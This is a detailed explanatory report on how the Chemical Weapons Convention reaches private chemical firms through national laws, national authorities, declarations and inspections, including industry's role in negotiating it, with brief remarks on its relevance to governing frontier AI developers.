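# National authorities and industry declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their use as a model for governing frontier AI developers

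## What the Chemical Weapons Convention asks of governments and companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its member states to destroy any they own. Governments began signing it in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. It now binds 193 states, known as States Parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a treaty body in The Hague, checks that they comply.

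Most of the chemicals that the OPCW monitors come from private firms, which are not parties to the treaty and have no direct obligations to the OPCW, so the Convention regulates them through their governments. Each State Party must pass laws that bind the people and companies on its territory, and must set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other states. This office usually also collects firms' reports on their chemical activities, which the treaty calls declarations, and escorts OPCW inspectors on plant visits.

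### What counts as a chemical weapon

A State Party to the Convention may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, which dates from the U.S. debate on ratification, notes that the ban on use extends to retaliation, and that states may not make military preparations to use such weapons or help anyone else break the rules.

Article II of the Convention, as published by the OPCW, defines chemical weapons as the following, "together or separately": toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions designed to release them, and equipment designed for use with those munitions. An empty shell designed to release nerve agent is therefore a chemical weapon, and so is a drum of the agent without a shell. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action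 on life processes. A precursor is any reactant used at any stage in making a toxic chemical.

Under those words alone, the stock of almost any chemical works would count as chemical weapons. The Convention therefore makes an exception, known as the general purpose criterion, for toxic chemicals and precursors that their holder intends for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

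Phosgene shows how the rule works. Armies on both sides of the First World War used it as a choking gas. Manufacturers today make it in bulk as an intermediate for polyurethane foams and polycarbonate plastics, and many plants consume it on site. Phosgene intended for the battlefield is a chemical weapon, but the same gas intended for making foam is not. Because intentions are hard to observe, the second half of the test, on quantity, matters. A firm that stockpiled far more phosgene than its processes or customers could use would fail it, whatever the firm said about its plans.

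The criterion also keeps the ban current as new chemicals are invented. The U.S. Senate report describes the definition as broad enough to cover known, unknown and future toxic chemicals, so a new agent is banned as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon. Chlorine, which water utilities use as a disinfectant, is on none of the treaty's lists, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to attack a town.

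This kind of ban has to apply to the chemical industry as well as to military depots. Earlier arms control agreements mostly limited missiles and other weapons that governments owned, and satellites could count many of them. But satellite images cannot show what a reactor vessel contains or who ordered the product. The negotiators also could not have outlawed phosgene without closing much of the plastics industry. So they let the trade continue and asked for enough information about it, and enough access to the plants, to make diversion to weapons hard to hide.

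### The three schedules and the other plants

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, to focus verification. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, gives the criteria for each.

Schedule 1 lists toxic chemicals that states developed or used primarily as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that can be used to make weapons and have some legitimate uses, but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. One example is thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas that is also an ingredient of some inks and dyes. Schedule 3 lists chemicals, such as phosgene, that can also be used to make weapons but that industry produces on a large scale for significant legitimate uses.

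A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), covers plant sites that make unlisted organic chemicals above a set quantity. Owners must declare these sites because they might be able to make weapons agents. For example, a pesticide works that has never handled a scheduled chemical may still have the reactors, pipework and staff to produce one.

The ban on chemical weapons also covers toxic chemicals that are not listed in the schedules. Under Article II, the schedules identify toxic chemicals for verification, which means declarations and inspections. A company can therefore commit a crime by supplying a chemical for a weapon, even if it never had to declare that chemical.

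### From the treaty to the state to the firm

Two articles extend the convention's obligations to factories. One of them, Article VI, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention* page reproduces in full, confirms each state's right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. It also requires the state to take "the necessary measures" to ensure that nobody uses them for other purposes on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The state must submit scheduled chemicals and the relevant plants to verification, give inspectors access, and make a first declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for that state, with further declarations every year.

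Article VI also limits what the OPCW may do. Its staff must avoid "undue intrusion" into permitted chemical activities and protect confidential information, and the article as a whole must operate without hampering economic or technological development. Companies can cite these clauses when an inspector asks for more than the treaty allows.

Article VII requires each State Party to prohibit individuals and companies from doing what the treaty forbids states to do. Each state must also tell the OPCW what laws and administrative measures it has adopted, as the OPCW explains in its guidance on national implementation. Under paragraph 4, restated in the OPCW's *Model NA decree*, a template for governments that have yet to set up such an office, each state must name an existing body or create a new one as its national authority, which handles liaison with the OPCW and the other member states.

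The treaty's description of the national authority's job mentions liaison but not factories, declarations or inspectors. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) confirms that the treaty gives no guidance on how to structure the authority, and describes the authority's role as coordinating the ministries, customs services, police forces and companies that share the work. One or two people inside an existing ministry may be enough in a country with little or no chemical industry, while a country with a large industry may want a separate agency.

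In the United States, *22 USC 6711* makes the Department of State the national authority, while the Department of Commerce writes the regulations for industry and helps companies prepare declarations and undergo inspections. Both departments need a domestic law, not just the treaty, to compel private companies. According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the power to demand declarations and inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which also sets penalties and requires the government to protect confidential business information.

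An American phosgene producer's duty to report therefore comes from American law. The company sends its figures to the US government, which includes them in its declaration to the OPCW. If the company turned inspectors away, it would break American law, and the United States, which promised access, would have to answer to the other States Parties. The OPCW cannot fine the company or take it to court.

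Every member state follows much the same calendar. Declarations of past activities are due within 90 days of the end of the year, and the OPCW (2026) reminded members that the deadline for 2025 was 31 March 2026. States also declare some activities in advance. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*, Britain sent its declaration of past activities for 2024 on 18 March 2025 and its forecast for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026 on 20 August 2025. Companies have to fill in forms before each of these dates. One reason India gave for its 2000 implementing law, in the accompanying explanation available on Indian Kanoon, was that someone would have to collect data continuously, and to deadlines, from industrial units across the country.

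### Who does what in The Hague

Three bodies make up the OPCW. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a seat, meets each year. *OPCW*, Quinn's summary of the 2021 session, describes the Conference's business as overseeing the treaty's implementation and reviewing compliance. The Conference also adopts the budget, which sets the number of industrial inspections for the year.

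The Conference elects the 41 members of the Executive Council, which handles business between the annual sessions, including concerns about compliance. Any State Party that suspects another of a violation can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in the suspected state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote to stop it.

The Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director-General, receives and checks the declarations and employs the inspectors. Its counterpart in each country is the national authority, to which it sends its questions, as it did for years about gaps in Syria's declaration of its weapons programme.

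### How much the system covers

Four states remained outside the Convention in September 2025. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed. States that stay out lose trade, because States Parties may not trade in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with them.

Eight States Parties, including the United States, Russia, India and Libya, declared that they possessed chemical weapons. OPCW reports still withhold the name of one of the eight at its request. Together they declared about 72,304 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Fourteen states also declared 97 factories for making chemical weapons, and they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful production. These figures cover only what governments chose to declare. With the declared stockpiles destroyed, more of the OPCW's routine work now goes to preventing new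 weapons than to destroying old ones, and 200 of its 229 inspections in 2024 were at industrial facilities.

The OPCW (2025), in its annual report for 2024, counted 5,502 declarable facilities in 80 states at the end of that year.

| Type of facility | Declarable facilities | Open to routine inspection | States reporting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 24 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 37 |
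| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 35 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 80 |
| All types | 5,502 | 5,072 | 80 |

Few facilities handle the most dangerous substances, and inspectors can visit every one. Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) make up 84 per cent of all listed facilities and are included because of what they might be able to make. Any system that tries to cover latent capability as well as known hazards is likely to include a similarly large share of mostly harmless sites, and somebody has to find them all, collect their paperwork and decide how often to inspect them.

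More than a hundred States Parties reported no declarable facility. They still need a law and a national authority, partly because chemicals are traded across borders. According to the same OPCW report, declarations for 2023 showed 124 States Parties involved in transfers of Schedule 3 chemicals totalling some 569,000 tonnes. A country with no phosgene plant may still import other Schedule 3 chemicals, and its customs officers have to recognise them.

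### The order of the work

The negotiators first needed the chemical industry to accept a system of declarations and inspections. A state that joins the convention then passes an implementing law and sets up a national authority. The authority works out which firms the rules cover, collects their declarations, checks them for mistakes and sends the result to the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat chooses sites to inspect and notifies the authority, which escorts the inspectors. The authority and the OPCW must protect the trade secrets they handle, and a firm may shield some of what inspectors would otherwise see, provided it can still show that it complies. The state must correct or punish errors, late filings and violations at home, and other governments may raise them in the Executive Council.

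People who design agreements on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, study this arrangement because private companies build most of those models for lawful customers, and a treaty between states would need a way to reach those companies. Thakur and Haru (2006) wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that the treaty's monitoring reached deeper and more broadly into the private sector than anyone had contemplated before or "emulated since".

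## How chemical companies came to accept declarations and inspections

Some American chemical companies made poison gas in the First World War, and the industry later lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. But in 1997 the industry's main trade association lobbied the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required far more of the association's members.

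Governments had two reasons to seek the chemical industry's agreement to declarations and inspections rather than try to impose them. The diplomats in Geneva knew little about how chemical plants run, and the parliaments that had to approve the treaty would listen to a large employer. In the United States alone, the industry had about 20,000 plants and employed 846,400 people in 1991, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry* (1993) by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of Congress. In *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the unfinished talks published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Bernauer expected early contact with companies to remove opposition before the treaty reached national parliaments.

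### What firms feared

Companies worried most about trade secrets. A reaction temperature or an additive may be the only reason one manufacturer gets a better yield than another, and a rival with a customer list could approach those customers. The inspectors would also be foreigners, and OTA noted that teams might include people from America's political adversaries and economic competitors, who could be tempted to collect more information than the treaty required.

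The next concern was cost. Firms would have to report production of controlled chemicals sooner than most domestic rules required, and some would need new accounting routines to do it. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the extra paperwork to be a marginal burden for large companies and a proportionately heavier one for small companies. Managers also had to consider what would happen if inspectors arrived during a production run and asked for samples.

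### Reputation, Rabta and export controls

According to OTA, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War convinced American chemical manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their image. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90 per cent of US chemical production capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons. The industry no longer made these weapons, so it had no sales to lose. It also preferred to help write the treaty rather than leave that to others, and it knew that opposing a ban on poison gas would look bad.

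In December 1984 methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. After the disaster, the public associated chemical companies with lethal gas. The CMA had first stated its support six years before the leak, but Bhopal helps to explain why companies later did more than make statements. In 1990, for example, Occidental Chemical refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for a new nerve-gas shell, even when the government tried to force the sale.

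For years, supporting the treaty had few consequences for the industry because negotiators were deadlocked over whether international inspectors could enter a country on demand. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections with no right of refusal, which forced companies to take the draft seriously. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, gives political change in the Soviet Union more weight than the general desire for compromise in explaining why states agreed to create the OPCW. In October 1987 the CMA's board formally endorsed the treaty, but with conditions. According to UNIDIR, the association wanted protection for confidential information, opposed any widening of the planned checks on industry, and said that no routine inspection system could be foolproof. Associations in Europe and Japan took similar positions.

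The Rabta affair then turned the spread of chemical weapons into a scandal about companies. The United States accused Libya of building a poison gas factory, disguised as a pharmaceutical plant, in the town of Rabta. The West German firm Imhausen-Chemie had helped to design and equip it, and some of the trade passed through Belgium. *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Zanders and Remacle 1991), a collection of conference papers, traces how the United States lost patience with West German inaction and took the dispute public just before an international conference on chemical weapons opened in Paris on 7 January 1989. The West Germans had some reason for caution, because their intelligence service had believed for more than five years that Libya had a chemical weapons plant at another site, Abu Kammash, and had withdrawn that assessment only in October 1988. But the Americans were right about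 Rabta. A German court sentenced the head of Imhausen to five years in prison in 1990, and Libya declared the plant to the OPCW after joining the Convention in 2004.

Governments responded with export controls. The European Community adopted new rules on 20 February 1989, and West Germany and Belgium tightened their national laws despite some resistance at home. The United States, Australia and other members of the Australia Group were already coordinating controls on weapons precursors. Without a treaty, exporters could expect more licensing requirements, which would differ from country to country, and the risk that an ordinary sale of pesticide equipment would end up in the newspapers. Many firms that had supplied Iraq's weapons programme insisted they had seen no reason for suspicion, but this was harder to claim after Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988.

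Rabta came too late to explain the CMA's endorsement. It mainly made other governments and companies treat the matter as urgent, and it gave the United States and Australia a reason to bring the whole industry together in one meeting.

### The Canberra conference

On 6 March 1989 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, announced that Australia would host a conference of governments and chemical companies on the trade in precursors and weapons-related technology. At the Paris conference that January, most Non-Aligned states had criticised export controls as discriminatory, because they could hold back peaceful technology while favouring states that already had chemical weapons.

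The Government-Industry Conference against Chemical Weapons opened in Canberra on 18 September 1989. About 400 delegates came from more than 60 countries, and the companies present accounted for about 95 per cent of world production capacity. Libya and Syria did not attend. In his *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons* (1989), Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, spoke mainly about the treaty and made a commercial case for it. He argued that credible inspections would let companies make and trade chemicals freely for civil purposes, and that honest traders were much more likely to face suspicion and discrimination without them.

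Two days later the trade associations of the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe issued a joint statement pledging to "work actively with governments to achieve a global ban on chemical weapons" and calling for the destruction of all stockpiles and weapons factories. Australia's chief industry delegate, Tom Reynolds, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* that the global industry had never made a joint statement before. The newspaper also listed Iran and Iraq as parties to the agreement, but the associations that OTA names as issuing the statement were all from rich industrial countries.

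The Los Angeles Times called the pledge a milestone because the major producers had previously been divided over such intrusive inspections of private industry. Developing countries had been the last to agree, because they feared that a ban would hold back their economies. The conference left the negotiators in Geneva to work out how the treaty would protect trade secrets, and it did not settle whether the Australia Group would lift its controls on trade between states that joined. The most useful result was a new industry forum, which kept meeting the negotiators regularly in Geneva.

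### Trial inspections

Some governments were already testing the draft treaty at working chemical plants. In June 1986, Australia submitted a paper on a trial inspection, according to the catalogue of the Harvard Sussex Program on chemical and biological weapons. In 1988, the negotiating committee proposed that other interested countries hold their own trials, and Sweden drew up a common outline for the trials.

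West Germany picked a difficult site for its trial inspection on 9 February 1989. It described the trial in a paper for the Conference on Disarmament (1989), the forum in Geneva where states negotiated the treaty. The plant stood inside a large chemical complex and made about 30 products with the same equipment. One was a common intermediate on the draft Schedule 2. The firm made about 100 tonnes of it a year in short runs, but the equipment could have produced ten times as much, and staff could switch to another product within a week. The inspectors had to establish that the firm had made as much of the chemical as it declared, and that it had made nothing on Schedule 1.

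The inspectors first visited on 24 January to settle the terms. The two sides agreed where the inspected unit began and ended, where the inspectors could take samples and which documents they could read. The firm excluded its reaction conditions, such as temperature, pressure and additives, from the inspection.

On the day of the inspection, five inspectors took samples from the unit and watched laboratory staff test them. They also combined the samples and checked for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. The managers had said none of the plant's materials for this product contained these, so a positive result would have suggested the unit had made something else, possibly a weapons agent. The inspectors then compared the feedstock the firm had bought with the product it had made, sold and stored. They read receipts, weight cards and sales lists on which the firm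 had covered the names of suppliers and customers but left the countries of destination visible.

The figures matched within the margin of error, and the tests found no trace of a Schedule 1 chemical. The West German experts concluded that this kind of accounting was convincing in a major company, where so many records depend on one another that large-scale falsification is almost impossible. They thought it would work less well for small firms or isolated units. They also warned that another unit in the same complex could make the same chemical, and that an international team arriving without an earlier visit would need more than a day. The trial tested the procedure well but showed little about whether inspectors could catch a cheat, because the firm knew the date and had agreed on the sampling points.

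In its trial inspection in March 1989, France made the inspectors' task harder by having the plant secretly divert a small amount of an intermediate. The three inspectors found the discrepancy, which the plant explained as an undeclared sale. The plant lost no production during the two-day inspection, so the fear of stoppages looked exaggerated. The fear of cost was better founded, because preparing for and hosting the inspectors took supervisors the equivalent of three months of a plant manager's time. The plant's laboratory was also too busy to analyse liquid samples in time, so the team had to use air samples instead.

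Britain concentrated on challenge inspections, which could take inspectors into military sites. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) describes how inspectors in the early British exercises grew frustrated and suspicious when they had to argue for access to each room, particularly if the room turned out to be empty. British officials therefore tried letting the inspectors choose where to look. At an air force base that stored nuclear weapons, the team could enter any 20 per cent of the bunkers. The base could not have known which bunkers would be safe for hiding chemical weapons, and the inspectors still did not learn what the whole site held. Canada tested a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical plant, and the Soviet Union held a trial challenge inspection at a military facility.

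Several of these lessons match the final treaty. The 1988 draft provided for initial visits, which both the West German and French teams found essential. The final treaty requires an initial inspection of each Schedule 2 plant open to inspection. It also requires a written agreement for each of these plants, unless the state and the OPCW decide that none is needed. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice, as the French had recommended, and may stay for up to 96 hours rather than just a day. The rules for challenge inspections include the British method of random selection.

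### Did industry write its own rules?

OTA credited the industry forum with several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections can be and protect business information. Will Carpenter, who chaired the CMA's working group on the treaty, said the companies had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would work technically. The resulting limits are convenient for plant managers. Outside Schedule 1, a site can expect at most two routine inspections a year. Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs receive 120 hours' notice of an inspection, which normally lasts no more than 24 hours. That much notice could also give a site time to hide a violation.

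But the companies also asked for more inspections. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts, which had opposed wider checks in 1987, proposed letting inspectors visit any chemical plant capable of making weapons agents or their precursors, choosing sites at random. Until then the draft had concentrated on plants that made listed dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The proposal served the Western companies' interests, because firms elsewhere would share the burden and each plant would rarely be inspected. It also closed a gap, because a government planning to cheat could have used a plant that made nothing on the lists.

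Governments then cut the proposal back. The United States liked it at first, but changed its mind when officials realised that it would open sensitive military sites to routine inspection. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower rule to protect their young chemical industries. The reduced proposal became the OCPF category.

So industry shaped the inspection procedures to suit itself, but mostly did not do the same with the rules on which plants are covered. American negotiators often cited trade secrets as a concern, but OTA judged that keeping foreign inspectors away from military and intelligence secrets was a much greater problem in the talks.

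### Trade limits and the US Senate vote

The Convention also gave companies a financial reason to want their governments to join, because it banned trade with non-member states in Schedule 1 chemicals and, three years after the Convention took effect, in Schedule 2 chemicals. A manufacturer of Schedule 2 chemicals in a non-member state would then lose its customers in every member state, and its foreign competitors could take them over. During those three years, member states could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members that certified a peaceful use, and they may still sell them Schedule 3 chemicals with such a certificate.

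American companies also hoped for looser export controls. OTA thought the United States might eventually align its strict rules on chemical exports to other member countries with the treaty, though it expected this to take several years. It thought the prospect gave industry "a strong incentive to support the treaty".

OTA's wider assessment in 1993 was cautious but favourable. It found that many companies that make, process or use chemicals would have to file declarations or receive inspectors, and that the government would struggle even to identify the smaller ones. OTA thought inspections might add only marginally to the risk of espionage, because competitors already had many other ways to steal secrets, and companies could reduce the risk by covering sensitive equipment and planning visits in advance. It was more worried that firms might sue on constitutional grounds to keep inspectors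 out, and so hold up the whole treaty, unless Congress settled the question by law.

The Senate did not vote until 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired its Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition, and critics argued that the treaty would burden thousands of American businesses and still fail to catch violators. The Clinton administration pulled a vote planned for September 1996 because it expected to lose. But the treaty was due to take effect on 29 April 1997 even if the United States had not joined, and in that case the trade limits would start to apply to American firms. The CMA estimated that they could lose about $600 million a year in export sales. This was only about 1 per cent of US chemical exports, but it gave senators a specific estimate of what rejecting the treaty would cost.

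The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before the deadline. The CMA's lobbying made it hard for opponents to present themselves as the defenders of business, since the largest chemical companies were asking for the regulation. It was probably not enough to win the vote by itself. The CMA had also backed the treaty in September 1996, when the votes were missing. What changed in between was the approaching deadline, a set of conditions that the administration negotiated with Republican senators, and a late endorsement from Bob Dole, the former Republican leader who had opposed the treaty the year before. (American companies still did not have to file declarations for some years, because Congress was slow to pass the law.)

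### The biological weapons protocol

Governments tried to repeat the process for biological weapons and failed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have introduced declarations and visits to sites such as vaccine plants and laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the chairman's draft, and the talks collapsed.

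American drug companies had opposed routine visits throughout. Their secrets were harder to protect than those of most chemical manufacturers, because a competitor who obtained a few cells of a valuable microbe could grow more. Their accounts were also less useful to inspectors. In the West German trial, inspectors could compare feedstock with product, because a given amount of raw material yields a predictable amount of chemical. But a few cells can multiply into a dangerous quantity within days, so a plant's records can balance even when a weapons programme has taken the cells it needs. Few drug companies would also have lost sales if their government had stayed out.

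But disputes between governments did more to defeat the protocol. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on verifying limits on AI, lists biodefence and export controls alongside commercial confidentiality among the causes. The US government feared that visits would expose its biodefence research, and doubted that they would catch a determined cheat. China, Iran and several other countries wanted the Australia Group to end its export controls, but its members refused. European governments also had large drug companies to protect, yet they were ready to accept the draft, which suggests that industry opposition was not decisive.

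The companies' opposition still mattered, because it gave the US administration a publicly defensible reason to refuse and left the protocol without a business lobby like the one that backed the chemical treaty in 1997. But a friendlier drug industry would probably not have saved the protocol, since the disputes over biodefence and export controls would have remained. The chemical negotiators had been luckier, because Moscow dropped its objections to inspections in 1987, just as the chemical companies were starting to engage. In 2001 the United States, the most powerful government in the negotiations, was moving away from accepting inspections, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system for them.

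## Passing the law and setting up a national authority

The Senate vote of April 1997 let the United States join the Convention, but it gave no official the power to require production figures from a chemical company. Every new State Party lacks that power until it passes a law and sets up an office to apply it. The United States took almost three years to put its rules in place. In July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, 27 States Parties had not reported any such law.

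### The seven initial measures

In 2013 the States Parties agreed on a list of seven "initial measures", the minimum legislation for a state that has no chemical weapons and no plants to declare. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), a yearly report to the Executive Council, counts how many of the 193 members have reported adopting each one.

The law needs the treaty's definitions of chemical weapons, toxic chemicals, precursors and permitted purposes. Without them, a ban could fail to cover unlisted poisons such as chlorine, or could outlaw their ordinary uses. By July 2025, 148 states had fully defined chemical weapons, but only 139 had fully defined permitted purposes. Some governments put the ban in a general penal code, where long treaty definitions do not fit. Some rely on a clause giving treaty terms the same meaning in domestic law.

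The law next needs to control scheduled chemicals, including by requiring traders to report imports and exports. Even a country without a chemical plant needs these controls. Otherwise its customs officers may have no legal ground to stop a drum of mustard-gas precursor, and its government cannot tell the OPCW which scheduled chemicals have been imported. Between 133 and 136 states had full reporting rules, depending on the schedule.

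The law must also extend the treaty's prohibitions to people and companies. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, the police could investigate the killings, but making the gas was not itself a crime in Japan. Parliament banned its manufacture in April 1995, a month after the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway.

Penalties are a separate item on the list because a prosecutor cannot seek punishment under a ban that sets none. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) offers sample clauses with the prison terms and fines left blank. It treats making a weapon, dealing illegally in scheduled chemicals and failing to file a declaration as separate offences, so that a legislature can punish a late declaration less severely than the production of a nerve agent. The kit describes its clauses as illustrations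 rather than model provisions because they have to fit very different legal systems. In 2025, 150 states reported full penalties for chemical weapons offences, and 139 reported them for offences involving scheduled chemicals.

Extraterritorial application means that a state's criminal law applies to its nationals abroad. Without it, a chemist could help a weapons programme in a country outside the treaty and return home without being prosecuted. This measure is the least common of the seven, with 132 states reporting full coverage. The treaty requires it only for individuals, but India's law also covers the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies.

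Ministries then need the legal power to issue regulations, so that parliament does not have to vote on every form, threshold and deadline. This power also matters when the treaty's schedules change. In November 2019, the OPCW's members agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, after a 2018 attack with one of them in Salisbury, England. The change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that it applied in the domestic law of only 82 States Parties. Another 12 were amending their laws, and the remaining 99 either had not acted or had not told the OPCW. States that copied the schedules into an act of parliament may need a new vote each time the schedules change, while states whose laws refer to the treaty's list may need to do nothing. The implementation kit suggests a clause that allows the list to be updated by regulation. Where the list has not been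 updated, the licensing and reporting rules do not cover Novichoks, although the general ban on chemical weapons may.

The last item is the national authority. Without one, the OPCW has nobody to send questions to, and companies have nowhere to send their figures. Somalia is the only State Party that has not designated one.

### Extra rules for states with declarable plants

States with declarable industry need further powers, which the OPCW's checklist for legislators, *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementing Legislation*, lists in a separate table. The most important is the power to require companies to report the data that the state must declare, when the treaty takes effect for that state and every year afterwards. Without this requirement, companies can legally choose not to report. In 2025, 118 states had full declaration rules for plants that make unlisted organic chemicals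 (OCPFs).

A state must also license any facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals. Otherwise it cannot limit who makes nerve agents for research or keep the national total below the treaty's ceiling of one tonne. Only 114 states reported full licensing rules. Inspectors need a legal right to enter, and site staff need a legal duty to help them. Without these, a plant manager could lawfully refuse entry and put the state in breach of the treaty. The remaining measure requires officials to keep companies' information confidential, which removes one of the stronger reasons for companies to withhold figures. It has been adopted by 127 states, more than any of these other rules on industry except the one on initial declarations.

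By the OPCW's count, 126 States Parties have adopted at least one of these additional measures, while only 80 have declarable facilities. However, some states with declarable facilities have not reported any additional measures. Only states with declarable facilities have to adopt the measures, but a government that cannot compel companies to report may not know whether it has any such facilities.

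### Where to put the office

The OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008) lists eleven basic functions for the authority, including collecting data, licensing plants, helping inspectors and enforcing the law. Few existing ministries do all of these, and the bodies that usually house the authority are each good at different ones.

A foreign ministry already has diplomats in The Hague and deals with other governments, and it will have to answer when another state questions a declaration. But it rarely regulates companies and has no list of chemical plants, so in most states the authority is a committee of several ministries, most often chaired by the foreign ministry.

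An industry or trade ministry knows the companies and employs people who understand what they make. Spain put its authority's secretariat in its industry and energy administration. The drawback is a conflict of interest. The same ministry usually has to help the industry grow, so it may hesitate to press a large employer over a missing form.

An export licensing office has legal powers, links with customs and staff who can recognise a weapons precursor from a shipping document. But it learns of chemicals mainly when they cross a border. A plant that makes phosgene and uses it all on site may never have applied for an export licence, so the office has to find it another way.

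A separate agency can build its own expertise, and the legislature knows who is responsible when something goes wrong. But such an agency is hard to justify in a country with only a few chemical plants, unless its staff can also work on a related treaty.

France divided the work among several ministries. Under the model decree, the foreign minister is the national authority and deals with the OPCW, the industry minister compiles declarations for most civilian plants, and the defence minister does the same for military sites. The customs minister handles trade, and the interior minister handles old munitions. Each task goes to people who know the subject, but inspection notices reach the foreign ministry first, and no one else can act on them until it forwards them. The decree therefore requires the ministry to do so without delay.

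The OPCW's template puts a small secretariat under a board of ministries and other bodies. The suggested board has thirteen members, including a university, the chamber of commerce and the chemical industry's association. These members give the board technical knowledge, but the industry association also gives the regulated companies a vote in the body that supervises their regulator. The secretariat would have the power to demand relevant information from anyone, and states can choose to give it its own inspectors.

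### Four national authorities compared

The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India chose four different arrangements.

| Country | Home of the national authority | Main law | Holder of the role in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State Department, with the Commerce Department responsible for industry | Act of 1998 | State Department, by statute |
| United Kingdom | Energy ministry | Act of 1996 | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero |
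| Australia | Statutory office in the foreign affairs portfolio | Act of 1994 | Geoffrey Shaw, Director General |
| India | Cabinet Secretariat | Act of 2000, in force from July 2005 | Sukriti Likhi, Chairperson |

The United States splits the work between the State Department, which is its foreign ministry, and the Commerce Department, where the bureau that licenses exports of sensitive goods also collects companies' declarations. When inspectors come, Commerce officials receive them together with the FBI and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction. Each agency contributes something useful, but they have to agree before the system can act.

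Britain's authority is in an energy ministry mainly because it began in the Department of Trade and Industry and moved as governments reorganised that department's work. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. Companies, universities and individuals must give the minister the information requested and let OPCW inspectors in. With a few exemptions, anyone who wants to make, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals needs a licence, and the authority issued licences to 11 organisations in 2025.

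A separate ministry, the Department for Business and Trade, issues Britain's export licences, and the national authority reviews applications that involve certain chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority*. The Act requires the minister to report to Parliament every year. The report for 2025 lists declarations, inspections and licences in detail but gives no figures for the authority's staff or budget, so Parliament cannot tell from it whether the authority has enough people to do its work.

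Australia has the most independent of the four authorities. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office began in 1974 as a nuclear safeguards office inside the country's atomic energy commission, and it now implements both the nuclear test-ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Director General holds powers directly under the three relevant acts, reports to the foreign minister and sends Parliament a separate annual report. Only one of the office's seven sections works on the convention, but it can draw on colleagues who have spent decades checking declarations and hosting inspectors at nuclear sites. The office's independence is still limited, because the government sends it a written statement of what it expects, most recently in February 2026.

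Australia passed its chemical weapons law in 1994, three years before the treaty took effect, which gave it time to prepare. India set up its authority, known as NACWC, by a government resolution on 5 May 1997, six days after the treaty took effect, but the law that gives the authority its powers came into force only in July 2005. Until then, the authority had a cabinet mandate but no act of its own to enforce.

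The Government of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) finally gave the authority strong powers. It can demand information from any person, order a company to close, and have its electricity or water cut off. But the central government controls the authority, and may refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the visit harmful to national security or to India's economic interests. American law likewise lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The treaty gives states no general right to refuse inspections. A national law can therefore include every item on the OPCW's checklist and still give the government a power to break the treaty.

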